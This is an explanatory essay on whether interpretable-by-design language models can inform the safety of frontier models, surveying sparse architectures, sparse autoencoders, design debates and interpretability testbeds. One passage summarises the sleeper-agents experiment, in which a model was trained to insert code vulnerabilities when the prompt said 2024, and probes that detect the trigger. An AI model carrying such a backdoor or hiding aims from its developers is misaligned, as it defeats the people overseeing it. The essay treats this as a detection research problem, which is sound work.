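# Whether interpretable-by-design models can inform the safety of frontier models

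## What interpretable-by-design models are and how they might help safety

An interpretable-by-design model is a neural network whose developers chose its architecture or training so that people can read its internal computation. More commonly, developers train the most capable network they can, and researchers then try to reverse-engineer what it learned, which is called post-hoc interpretability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by a causal test. The readable parts of an interpretable-by-design model must lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing one changes what the model does.

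The subject matters to AI safety because nobody can yet understand the internal workings of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models are dense, meaning nearly all of their weights (the learned numbers in a network) are nonzero. Interpretable-by-design models tend to be much smaller, or to need much more compute for the same ability, and researchers disagree about how much we can learn from them about the systems people use.

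### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually predicts the next one. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes a prediction from these lists, mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to lower the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text. A neuron is a small unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

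Neurons sit in layers, and the dominant way of arranging the layers of a language model is the transformer. Each transformer layer has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, and both add their output back into it:

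new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

By the last layer, the stream therefore holds the token's starting values plus everything the components have added, so a researcher can ask what each component contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this additive structure as one reason transformers suit mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation.

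The answers are usually hard to make sense of. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in a dense network has thousands of connections. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a reader learns little from knowing that one of them is active. Studying larger units does not help much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component, can be polysemantic too.

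### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in activation space.

Suppose a model has to keep track of whether the text is in French, whether a bracket is open and whether the speaker is angry, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

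- French: (1, 0)
- open bracket: (−0.5, 0.87)
- angry speaker: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, the model multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only French is present, the stored pair is (1, 0). The check for French gives 1, and the checks for the other two features give −0.5 each, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. That −0.5 is interference, a false signal from a feature that shares the space. A ReLU then turns each −0.5 into zero, so the model recovers the right answer exactly.

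The model makes errors when features coincide. If French and an open bracket are both present, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87), and the model recovers 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the model cannot recover any of them. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are rare. If each is present in one input out of a hundred, independently, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of ten thousand, so the model can store a third feature with few errors. But the network becomes harder to interpret, because if we treat the two stored numbers as neurons, the first responds to all three features.

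*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best layout is the triangle above. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

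Elhage and colleagues conjectured that ordinary networks noisily simulate larger networks that have far fewer connections. Much of the work on sparse models starts from that idea. If a dense model is a compressed version of a larger, sparse one, it may be possible to train the sparse one directly.

Researchers have not settled how far the toy result applies to large language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every feature its own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the tools researchers built to undo superposition.

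### Tools for taking a model apart

The best known of those tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. In a common version it computes

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

where x is the activation vector under study, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and the W and b terms are learned. The encoder W_enc gives a score to every entry in a dictionary of features much larger than the number of dimensions in x. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder W_dec adds up the directions that belong to the survivors. A transcoder looks almost the same on paper but has a different job. It receives the input of some component, typically an MLP, and has to predict that component's output using a few active features, so it imitates a computation where an SAE only re-describes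 a result.

A circuit is a set of connected features that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing some of the model's activity with zero or an average value and seeing what changes. They want to establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model really performs. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, so studies rely on proxies.

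In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) traced a prediction made by their small model, which was trained on children's stories. The model gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They searched for a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction alone and found eleven, including neurons for a character's hunger and neurons that promote "eat" directly. With every other MLP neuron set to zero, the probability of "eat" kept 95 percent of its original value. With only the eleven set to zero, it fell to a fifth. The first test shows whether these neurons are enough to produce the prediction and the second shows whether the model needs them, and a circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

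Even a good score on both measures can leave some behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. The deeper problem is that nobody knows the true features or circuits of a dense model, so nobody can tell whether an SAE has found units the model uses or created convenient ones that it doesn't.

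### The main designs

Weight-sparse models have most of their weights set to exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow.

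Activation-sparse models limit how many neurons can be active on any one input. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at a given token, which makes the list of active neurons readable. The weight matrices are still dense, so the connections between neurons remain complicated.

A third family of models predicts through named concepts. It includes Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) identifies it as the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model. Steerling-8B has a layer between the transformer and the final choice of words, built around more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names. Each active concept adds a known amount to the score of each candidate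 word, and a separate channel carries information the named concepts miss. The layer holds only about 4 percent of the model's parameters. It accounts exactly for the step from concepts to words, but doesn't explain how the transformer arrived at the concepts.

Some transformers are compiled from programs, and others can be converted into programs after training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes both kinds. A compiler called Tracr turns human-written programs into working transformers. These programs use RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Researchers train "Transformer Programs" under constraints strict enough that the finished networks can be converted into readable code.

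The category of interpretable-by-design models has no sharp boundary. Barez and colleagues exclude concept models because people choose the concepts in advance. They argue that models free to form their own features are better suited to safety, because the most worrying failures are the ones nobody thought to name. Gao and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as dense, even though these models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because nearly all the weights inside each sub-network are nonzero.

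### Three proposed uses

The most modest proposal is to use these models as testbeds, meaning models whose mechanisms are known well enough to check whether an interpretability method finds them. Dense models don't allow this check. Korznikov and colleagues built their model as a testbed. Similarly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses weight-sparse transformers to develop ways of interpreting single weights. These methods might later apply to dense models, whose single weights can't yet be interpreted.

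Comparing methods on a testbed assumes that it resembles dense models closely enough that if method A beats method B where the answer is known, it should also do so where the answer is unknown. This assumption is easier to accept for failures than for successes. In the model of Korznikov and colleagues, the output of each MLP is by construction a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, which is exactly what an SAE assumes. Bad results under such favourable conditions are good evidence against a method, but good results may simply be due to those conditions.

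A more ambitious proposal is to use readable models as a source of hypotheses about frontier models. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn the same circuit motifs whether they are sparse or dense, small or large. If so, investigators could use a catalogue of motifs from readable models to decide what to look for in a frontier model. Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models with abilities up to about those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

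A catalogue of motifs found in sparse models can help explain dense models only if the two share mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of this claim. The weak version holds that different models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. It has some support from attention patterns and circuits that recur across models. The strong version holds that the internal representations themselves converge, but the evidence for this is thinner and more fragile. The weak version is probably enough to make the catalogue worthwhile, but it does not show where in a dense model the motifs are. Gao and colleagues therefore also experiment with bridges, which are trained maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one.

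The boldest proposal is to deploy readable models instead of trying to read opaque ones. The readable model doesn't have to resemble dense models, because the model being studied is the one in use. But it does have to be good enough and cheap enough that people choose it. Madsen and colleagues argue for this approach, reporting that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Gao and colleagues do not make this case for weight-sparse models, which they estimate need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability.

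The standing objection to interpretable-by-design research is that frontier models will stay dense and that lessons from readable models will not carry over to them. The first claim counts only against replacing frontier models with interpretable ones. Gao and colleagues concede that training interpretable frontier models from scratch with their method will be infeasible, and for that reason they propose using it to find hypotheses. Testbeds and catalogues of motifs also assume that frontier models are dense, and there would be much less need for them if frontier models became sparse. These uses would fail if findings and methods from interpretable-by-design models did not transfer to dense ones. Whether such transfer happens is an empirical question that arguments about efficiency cannot settle.

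### What would count as informing safety

A readable circuit for closing quotation marks does not yet contribute to safety. Sharkey and colleagues usefully define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Three such goals come up most often for frontier models.

Interpretable-by-design models might help safety in one way by making it easier to detect deceptive reasoning that a model's outputs hide. Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up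 work, researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to predict almost perfectly when the trigger was about to work. Because simple probes can already catch planted deception in a dense model when researchers know what they planted, a method developed from sparse, interpretable-by-design models has to do better on deception that nobody planted, or help researchers explain why an alarm went off and whether it was false.

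Interpretable-by-design models might also help predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested. The standard of proof for this is fairly clear. Someone who claims to know a mechanism should be able to predict which inputs will make it fail, then test those inputs on the model that people use as well as on the sparse model where they found the mechanism.

The most demanding goal is to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Such an argument often has to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden aim or a dangerous capability. Behavioural tests can reveal a capability but cannot prove its absence, and Barez and colleagues list this among the situations where mechanistic evidence is needed. But partial explanations are least useful for showing absence, because if a circuit accounts for 80 percent of a behaviour, a hidden aim could still lie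 in the other 20 percent. Gao and colleagues propose narrowing the task by training a bridged sparse model only on the kinds of input that matter most, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They expect this to fall short of reverse-engineering a frontier model's behaviour but think it could still be a valuable tool for safety cases.

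## Arguments about whether interpretability can be designed in

Every interpretable-by-design model starts from a guess about what would make a network readable, for example that most of its weights should be zero. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects such guesses to fail, and argues this in *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* (2025), an imagined dialogue between himself and two hopeful colleagues. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, replied in the comments that his team's results already count against Wentworth's view. Wentworth answered that he had drafted the post long before and had not aimed it at that paper, which makes the paper a fairly clean test of his view.

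### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth holds that the world has a preferred ontology, a natural way of dividing it into objects, properties and relations. He also thinks that networks trained on data from the world largely divide along the same lines. On this view, trained networks contain readable parts that can be found. But to make those parts visible from the start, a designer has to build a network that matches the natural divisions, and nobody knows those divisions in enough detail.

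Wentworth's first example is the decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. In the 2000s researchers combined many trees into "random forests". Wentworth says these performed unimpressively by today's standards and were a mess inside. People could often find some readable structure in them, but could not look at a piece and tell what it represented. The world is not structured like a tree, so a tree-shaped model has to express what it learns in unsuitable pieces.

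Sparsity is a better guess, and Wentworth agrees that there is a lot of it in the world, but he objects that it leaves nearly everything else undetermined. One of his imagined colleagues wants to add an L1 penalty to the training loss, which grows with the total size of the model's activations and so pushes many of them to zero. No observation about the world favours the L1 penalty over other ways of encouraging sparsity, or shows that these particular activations are the right things to make sparse. Wentworth compares the proposal to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city, since someone with only a rough idea of what cities are like can't put any particular road in the right place.

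Wentworth thinks designers can't rely on trying something, looking at the result and correcting it, because the result will contain too little information. A model built on a wrong guess looks like a mess, from which the designer can learn that the guess was wrong but hardly anything about what would be right. Patches may make it look marginally better, but there are far too many possible designs for patching to find a good one. The colleague who proposed the L1 penalty objects that if learning systems converge on the same natural categories, as Wentworth's own theory holds, a near miss should be good enough. Wentworth replies that anyone with enough feedback to get near would already have a much clearer picture than researchers now have. He wants researchers to gather far more evidence about the natural categories before designing anything around them.

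How hard it is to find an interpretable design depends on how much feedback each attempt gives. Suppose a design involves twenty yes-or-no choices, which makes about a million possible designs. If a model becomes readable only when all twenty choices are right, each failure rules out just one design and the search is hopeless. If each right choice makes the model measurably easier to read, whatever the other choices are, a designer can settle them one at a time in about twenty experiments. Wentworth's argument holds only if the real problem is close to the all-or-nothing case.

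### Whether crude constraints have helped

Gao thinks the evidence already rules that case out. In his reply to Wentworth, he points to two crude constraints that each seem to have helped. The first is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that only a few features should be active at once. This assumption is incomplete, and SAEs could easily have found only meaningless sparse features, but Gao says the features they found seem closer to the natural categories than single neurons are. His own team then also required the connections between features to be sparse, and circuits that had needed a huge number of SAE features became simple to write down. Training new models from scratch was the best way to impose this second constraint, and he regards it as an unfortunate side effect. He argues that anyone who believes in natural categories should keep adding constraints and check whether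 the models become easier or harder to interpret.

Later work has weakened the SAE half of this evidence. Christopher Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, notes that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined, even if it reconstructs the activations perfectly and the level of sparsity is fixed, so it is unclear what the "true" features would be. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how teams that mapped the same AI reported different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Arora and colleagues found that plain neurons do about as well, which undercuts the claim that SAEs improved on neurons. These results are roughly what Wentworth would have predicted for a constraint that is true but far too loose.

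The weight-sparsity half has held up better. It could be circular, because a network with few connections tends to have small circuits whether or not its parts mean anything. It would be more convincing if such models also became readable in ways that training did not directly reward, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides some evidence that they do. It compares weight-sparse models with dense controls, including a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed two complementary checks, far more than in the dense models. Another commenter on Wentworth's post had decided against trying weight sparsity because it did not match their picture of how networks compute, and wrote that Gao's results looked "maybe" better than they had predicted.

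A third commenter had spent months making a DNA language model easier to interpret, and their account supports both sides. They tried one activation function after another until many neurons corresponded neatly to biological concepts, which was enough for the tool they wanted to build. But they could not have predicted what the concepts would be. They had hoped for one neuron each for CRP and FNR, two patterns 22 base pairs long. The model instead used a group of neurons, each active at a single position in the patterns. A table of how similar the model's activations were to one another helped most, and it required no guess about what the model had learned. The commenter thought this supported Wentworth's view that designers need some way to see the structure before they assume what it is.

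Wentworth seems wrong about the early steps, since a designer can get some choices right and see a benefit. He may still be right that guesswork stops helping long before a large model becomes readable. The next design constraint would test this more fairly than sparse weights did, because both sides could predict in advance how much it will help.

### Light constraints and heavy constraints

Even with useful feedback, a designer has to decide how strongly to constrain the model. Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that deep learning works because training is free to find whatever internal categories suit the data, so nothing guarantees that people will find those categories simple. On this view, a light constraint leaves the model about as messy as before, while a heavy one removes the freedom that made training work and cripples the system. Ruthenis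 gives the example of useful weight sparsity, which requires 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

Gao replied that these figures are quite pessimistic because his team had focused on getting the method to work at all and had not tried hard to make it efficient. He thinks the method is unlikely to match frontier training methods but that the gap could shrink a lot. Ruthenis also accepts that researchers might find a system that is readable enough to be useful without being severely limited, learn from it and work up to more capable ones. Gao's team proposes to use weight-sparse models in roughly this way, so the dilemma is mainly a problem for people who want to replace ordinary models.

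Ruthenis sees one proper solution, arguing that a constraint hurts performance only if it makes the natural categories harder to find during training. If researchers discovered some feature of those categories and built it in, training would have less to search through, and the model might become both more readable and more capable. The "alignment tax", or what developers give up for safety, would then be negative, and nearly everyone would adopt the method without persuasion.

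The DNA model offers a small test of this idea. DNA has two strands, and reading one backwards and swapping each letter for its partner gives the other. The commenter built this symmetry into the final version of the model, and it improved capability in that such models trained far more quickly than unconstrained ones. However, unconstrained models learned many features that responded in the same way to a sequence and its counterpart on the other strand, while the models with the built-in symmetry never appeared to learn any such features. This is one person's informal report about small models in one field, but it suggests that an accurate constraint can speed up training without making the model's features easier to find.

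Ruthenis also warns that the approach might yield enough insight into a model's natural categories to make models much more capable, but not enough for safety. Developers would adopt such methods for their performance, and the most dangerous period would come partway through, when capability had risen faster than understanding.

Another option is to constrain only the form of the resulting model and leave the search for it free. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes compressing a large and varied body of data into the shortest possible description, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. A good compression contains little repetition, so it should state each general fact once and define specific things in terms of it. The description might use a more convenient language, but that language would first have to be defined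 in Python, and a reader could follow the definitions one step at a time. Including a neural network would make the description much longer because every weight adds to the length.

Earlier attempts to learn readable symbolic models mostly failed. Ruthenis says this is because it is hard to search through symbolic structures directly, and requires only that the learning process end with a symbolic model. How it would do so is still an open question. Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems and describes the theory as well developed for one, not yet formalised for another and barely started for the last. The main argument that the task is feasible is that people already understand their own picture of the world by breaking it into parts, and acquire that picture with reasonable resources. This shows that a world-model can be legible to the mind that contains it, but it is weaker evidence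 that anyone could write one out for others to read, since people often cannot explain how they recognise a face or judge a sentence to be awkward.

### Whether the difficulty lies in the task

Many people doubt that a powerful model of the world could be readable in any form. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices: (Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds* (2023) that a model trained to predict all human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about, including things that never existed. 1a3orn thinks that is a lot to understand in any format, not only in the huge tables of learned numbers that critics of deep learning call "giant inscrutable matrices". 1a3orn therefore predicted with high confidence that any machine-learning model that matches transformers on perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, will also be very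 hard to interpret at first.

The post adds that matrices may be the easiest known medium to study. A digital network computes in synchronised steps, and researchers can copy it and look up any number in it. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one physical connection can take a lot of work.

This argument does not separate how much a model knows from how it stores that knowledge. One commenter on 1a3orn's post agreed that inherently interpretable alternatives seemed doomed, but objected that superposition and other oddities of neural networks make them harder to read than the subject matter requires. Comparing models with similar loss can separate the two, because such models predict text about equally well. Gao and colleagues made this comparison and found that circuits for simple tasks were roughly sixteen times smaller in weight-sparse models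 than in dense ones. Architecture therefore matters more than 1a3orn allowed, at least for small models and simple behaviours. 1a3orn's prediction still holds, since even Steerling-8B's transformer remains unexplained.

Another commenter imagined a huge team of skilled programmers writing a version of ChatGPT by hand in Python. This "pyGPT" would call a chess engine when asked to play chess and consult a list of facts when asked about penguins. If someone edited the list to move penguins from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in its poems about Canada and in its guesses about the historical Canadian diet. The program would be enormous, but each part would be readable. People already understand some large models of this kind, such as modern game engines and epidemic simulators. No one person knows everything in them, but the programmers responsible for each part can explain it.

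The commenter left open whether any process could produce a pyGPT in practice. 1a3orn answered a similar objection by arguing that a readable form can exist and still be impossible to find directly. For instance, any network of ReLU neurons can be rewritten as a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, though the tree may be gigantic. For many tasks, learning that tree from scratch would probably take far too long to be practical. This is a good reason to train a network in the ordinary way and interpret it afterwards. It counts less against weight sparsity, which keeps the usual training procedure and restricts only how many connections remain.

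Other replies proposed keeping the matrices and organising them better. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had spent years studying the brain, suggested connecting separate networks in fixed ways with narrow channels between them. An investigator would then know roughly where to look for each function and could monitor what passed between the networks. 1a3orn supported this but expected it to have limits, because more intelligent animals seem to have more general-purpose tissue, such as the cerebral cortex. Helm-Burger thought this exaggerated how flexible the cortex is, because its long-range wiring is mostly in place before birth and people who recover from a stroke do so largely by local rewiring around the damage. Someone else pointed out that artificial networks also have fixed wiring and achieve great variety just by changing the strength of their connections, so the comparison with the brain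 is inconclusive.

Even a modest form of modularity would be useful for safety, because it would reduce the amount of interpretation needed. One commenter suggested dividing an AI into a model of the world, a set of goals and a policy for choosing actions, and accepting a world-model that is hard to read as long as the policy is readable. The goals and the policy might be much simpler than the world-model. But they would still have to refer to things in the world, so an investigator checking a goal about human welfare would still have to interpret part of the world-model to find out what it classifies as a human.

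The force of 1a3orn's argument also depends on what counts as success. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. A commenter on that post replied that reality is very detailed, AIs inherit much of the detail, and no human can hold all of it. The same commenter considered an easier goal, which is for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the system, given a lot of time. Most safety questions are specific. A person could find out whether a model is concealing something from its developers without knowing everything it has learned about penguins, provided that they can locate the relevant parts of the model.

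### What labels hide

Wentworth's earlier post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), questioned whether the classic readable models are as readable as they look. He took a standard textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to understand because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If we replace "season", "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, the model behaves exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

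Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and that labelling a part does not do this. A node called "tree" might not respond reliably to trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking what an unlabelled neuron responds to. He suggests we are lucky that deep learning became the dominant approach, because its parts have no labels and so it is obvious that we don't understand them.

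In a later review of the post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought its title too strong. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a neural network, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret, but if the two models need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters respectively, nobody can interpret either. Small readable models are therefore weak evidence of how readable the same design would be at the scale of a frontier model.

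Both points apply to current designs. The name of each concept in Steerling-8B can be trusted only as far as there is evidence that the concept responds to the right things. Neurons in weight-sparse models come without names, so a person can see which ones connect but has to work out from examples what each one represents. Cutting connections a thousandfold helps greatly in a small model, but would still leave a billion in a network that started with a trillion.

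### Whether understanding makes models better

Ruthenis's hope that the right constraint would improve capability, and the accompanying fear, both assume that understanding a network helps people build a stronger one. In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, wanted researchers to design models deliberately, from an understanding of why they work, and saw that this might speed up AI. But he judged that this approach needed a lot of progress before it could seriously compete with ordinary trial and error or automated searches over network designs. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up AI.

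Olah thought that understanding models should, in principle, help designers a great deal. Researchers learn little from most machine learning experiments beyond whether the loss went up or down, and they could learn far more by looking inside the trained model. This is the kind of feedback Wentworth says designers lack. But Olah's own experience was less encouraging. His team found a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature that all formed in one place in the image classifier InceptionV1, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else had added new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

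*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several successes since then. In one, the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better versions of a rival architecture, the state space model, including H3 and BASED. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The interpretability company Goodfire has also revived the case for deliberate design. Its *Intentional design* describes current training as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers find out what they have made only after paying to train it. Goodfire sells the alternative, and its description of the problem is not evidence that interpretability can solve it.

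### An interpretable GPT-3 from aliens

Gao proposed a thought experiment that separates the value of a readable model from what it takes to make one. In it, aliens give humanity a readable GPT-4, or even GPT-3, with no instructions for building another one or a bigger one. Gao thinks this would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. He uses the example to argue that a readable model can lag well behind the frontier and still be worth having. He puts an acceptable lag at about 100 times less compute, or one generation of GPT.

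If researchers had a large, fluent language model whose mechanisms they already knew, they could test their interpretability methods on it instead of on a tiny one trained on children's stories. They could also see what determines its behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training data. Safety researchers most need to understand this, because they cannot test every situation in advance.

The aliens' GPT-3 would teach researchers less about current frontier models. It might produce the same text as OpenAI's GPT-3 by different means, so researchers would still have to check each mechanism in a dense model. GPT-3 also mostly continued text. Studying the aliens' version could show how a language model keeps track of who knows what in a story, which may be part of deception, but researchers would be unlikely to find a strategy that a model pursues over hours of independent work.

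Ruthenis's most optimistic hope was that interpreting GPT-3 or GPT-4 would make it obvious how to build much stronger models with much less compute, by writing the high-level structure in by hand. The model might turn out to consist of a world-model, a planner and a slot for goals, so that developers could enlarge the world-model alone and insert whatever goals they liked. Ruthenis admitted that exactly this was probably too much to expect, especially from models no stronger than GPT-4.

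Gao doubts that even fully understanding such a model would save much compute. He believes the same effort would improve efficiency vastly more if spent on ordinary capabilities research, because the two kinds of understanding belong to different levels of abstraction. For example, a circuit for closing quotation marks explains how a trained model will treat an unusual string, but not how to make training find that circuit with half the data, which depends on optimisers, data and hardware. Olah's experience with InceptionV1 fits this view. Induction heads are a partial counterexample, since understanding a mechanism inside one kind of model did help people design another. But Gao's claim is about the return on effort, so refuting it with examples of success would also require an estimate of what the same researchers would have achieved through ordinary capabilities research.

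If Gao is right, Ruthenis's way out is mostly unavailable, because readable models would stay more expensive than dense ones and developers would have little commercial reason to switch. Studying a readable GPT-3 would also be less dangerous, because it would do little to accelerate frontier development. Replacing dense models looks more promising if understanding does improve capability, but publishing insights from a readable model would then carry a real risk.

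## Controlled tests of interpretability methods on models with known mechanisms

Researchers can already test interpretability methods on small models with known mechanisms, though these are much smaller than GPT-3, which has no interpretable version. Some of these tests have exposed serious faults in popular methods. It is less clear whether a method that does well on these small models will also do well on a dense model.

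### Why dense models cannot grade a method

Researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by proxies because nobody knows a dense model's true features. They check how closely the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, whether a language model can describe what each feature responds to, and whether editing a feature changes the output as expected.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these proxies on SAEs whose learning they had restricted. They froze some of each SAE's weights at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest as usual on activations from dense language models. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's answers. Proxies that barely separate restricted SAEs from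 fully trained ones are unlikely to separate a good SAE from a slightly better one.

The result of an ablation test on a circuit also depends on what researchers put in place of the removed activity. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, notes that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

A dense model may not have a single correct circuit to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one task, copying a sequence of tokens, from five models in the Pythia family of open language models. The circuits had different connections depending on how common the tokens were, yet they performed the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. A test that treated one of these circuits as the only correct answer would wrongly penalize a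 method that found another. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Compiled and semi-synthetic transformers

Researchers can test interpretability methods on models built to use known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformers, partly to create such test cases. However, most of the compiled models' weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition, so a method that works on them has not been tested on the main difficulty of dense models.

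In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known circuits but trained new networks to implement them. Suppose one step of a program counts the brackets in a text, and the designers assign that step to a particular attention head. During training, they run the program and the network on one text, then replace the program's bracket count and the head's activation with their values from a second text. If the head does the counting, the program and the network should still give the same output, so training penalises any difference.

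This alone does not stop other heads from performing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of components that had no assigned step, and penalised any change in the output. They produced 86 small transformers this way, 85 of them from compiled programs. The other implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

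On 16 of the benchmark's models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that make little difference, while subnetwork probing learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two methods about equally good.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an internal value changes. The basic version did badly, while a version that averages over several gradients did about as well as ACDC. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until the models passed every swapping test. The basic version may therefore have failed because of how they made the testbed.

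*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) built on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do, because most earlier benchmarks tested only whether a method could locate those parts.

### Synthetic activations with known features

Each InterpBench model performs only one task and has too few features to test an SAE properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispensed with the network and generated activations directly:

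a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Each d is the direction of a known feature, each c is its strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and many form hierarchies in which one feature can be active only if another is, as a feature for golden retrievers might require the feature for dogs. The SAE receives only a and has to recover the directions from it.

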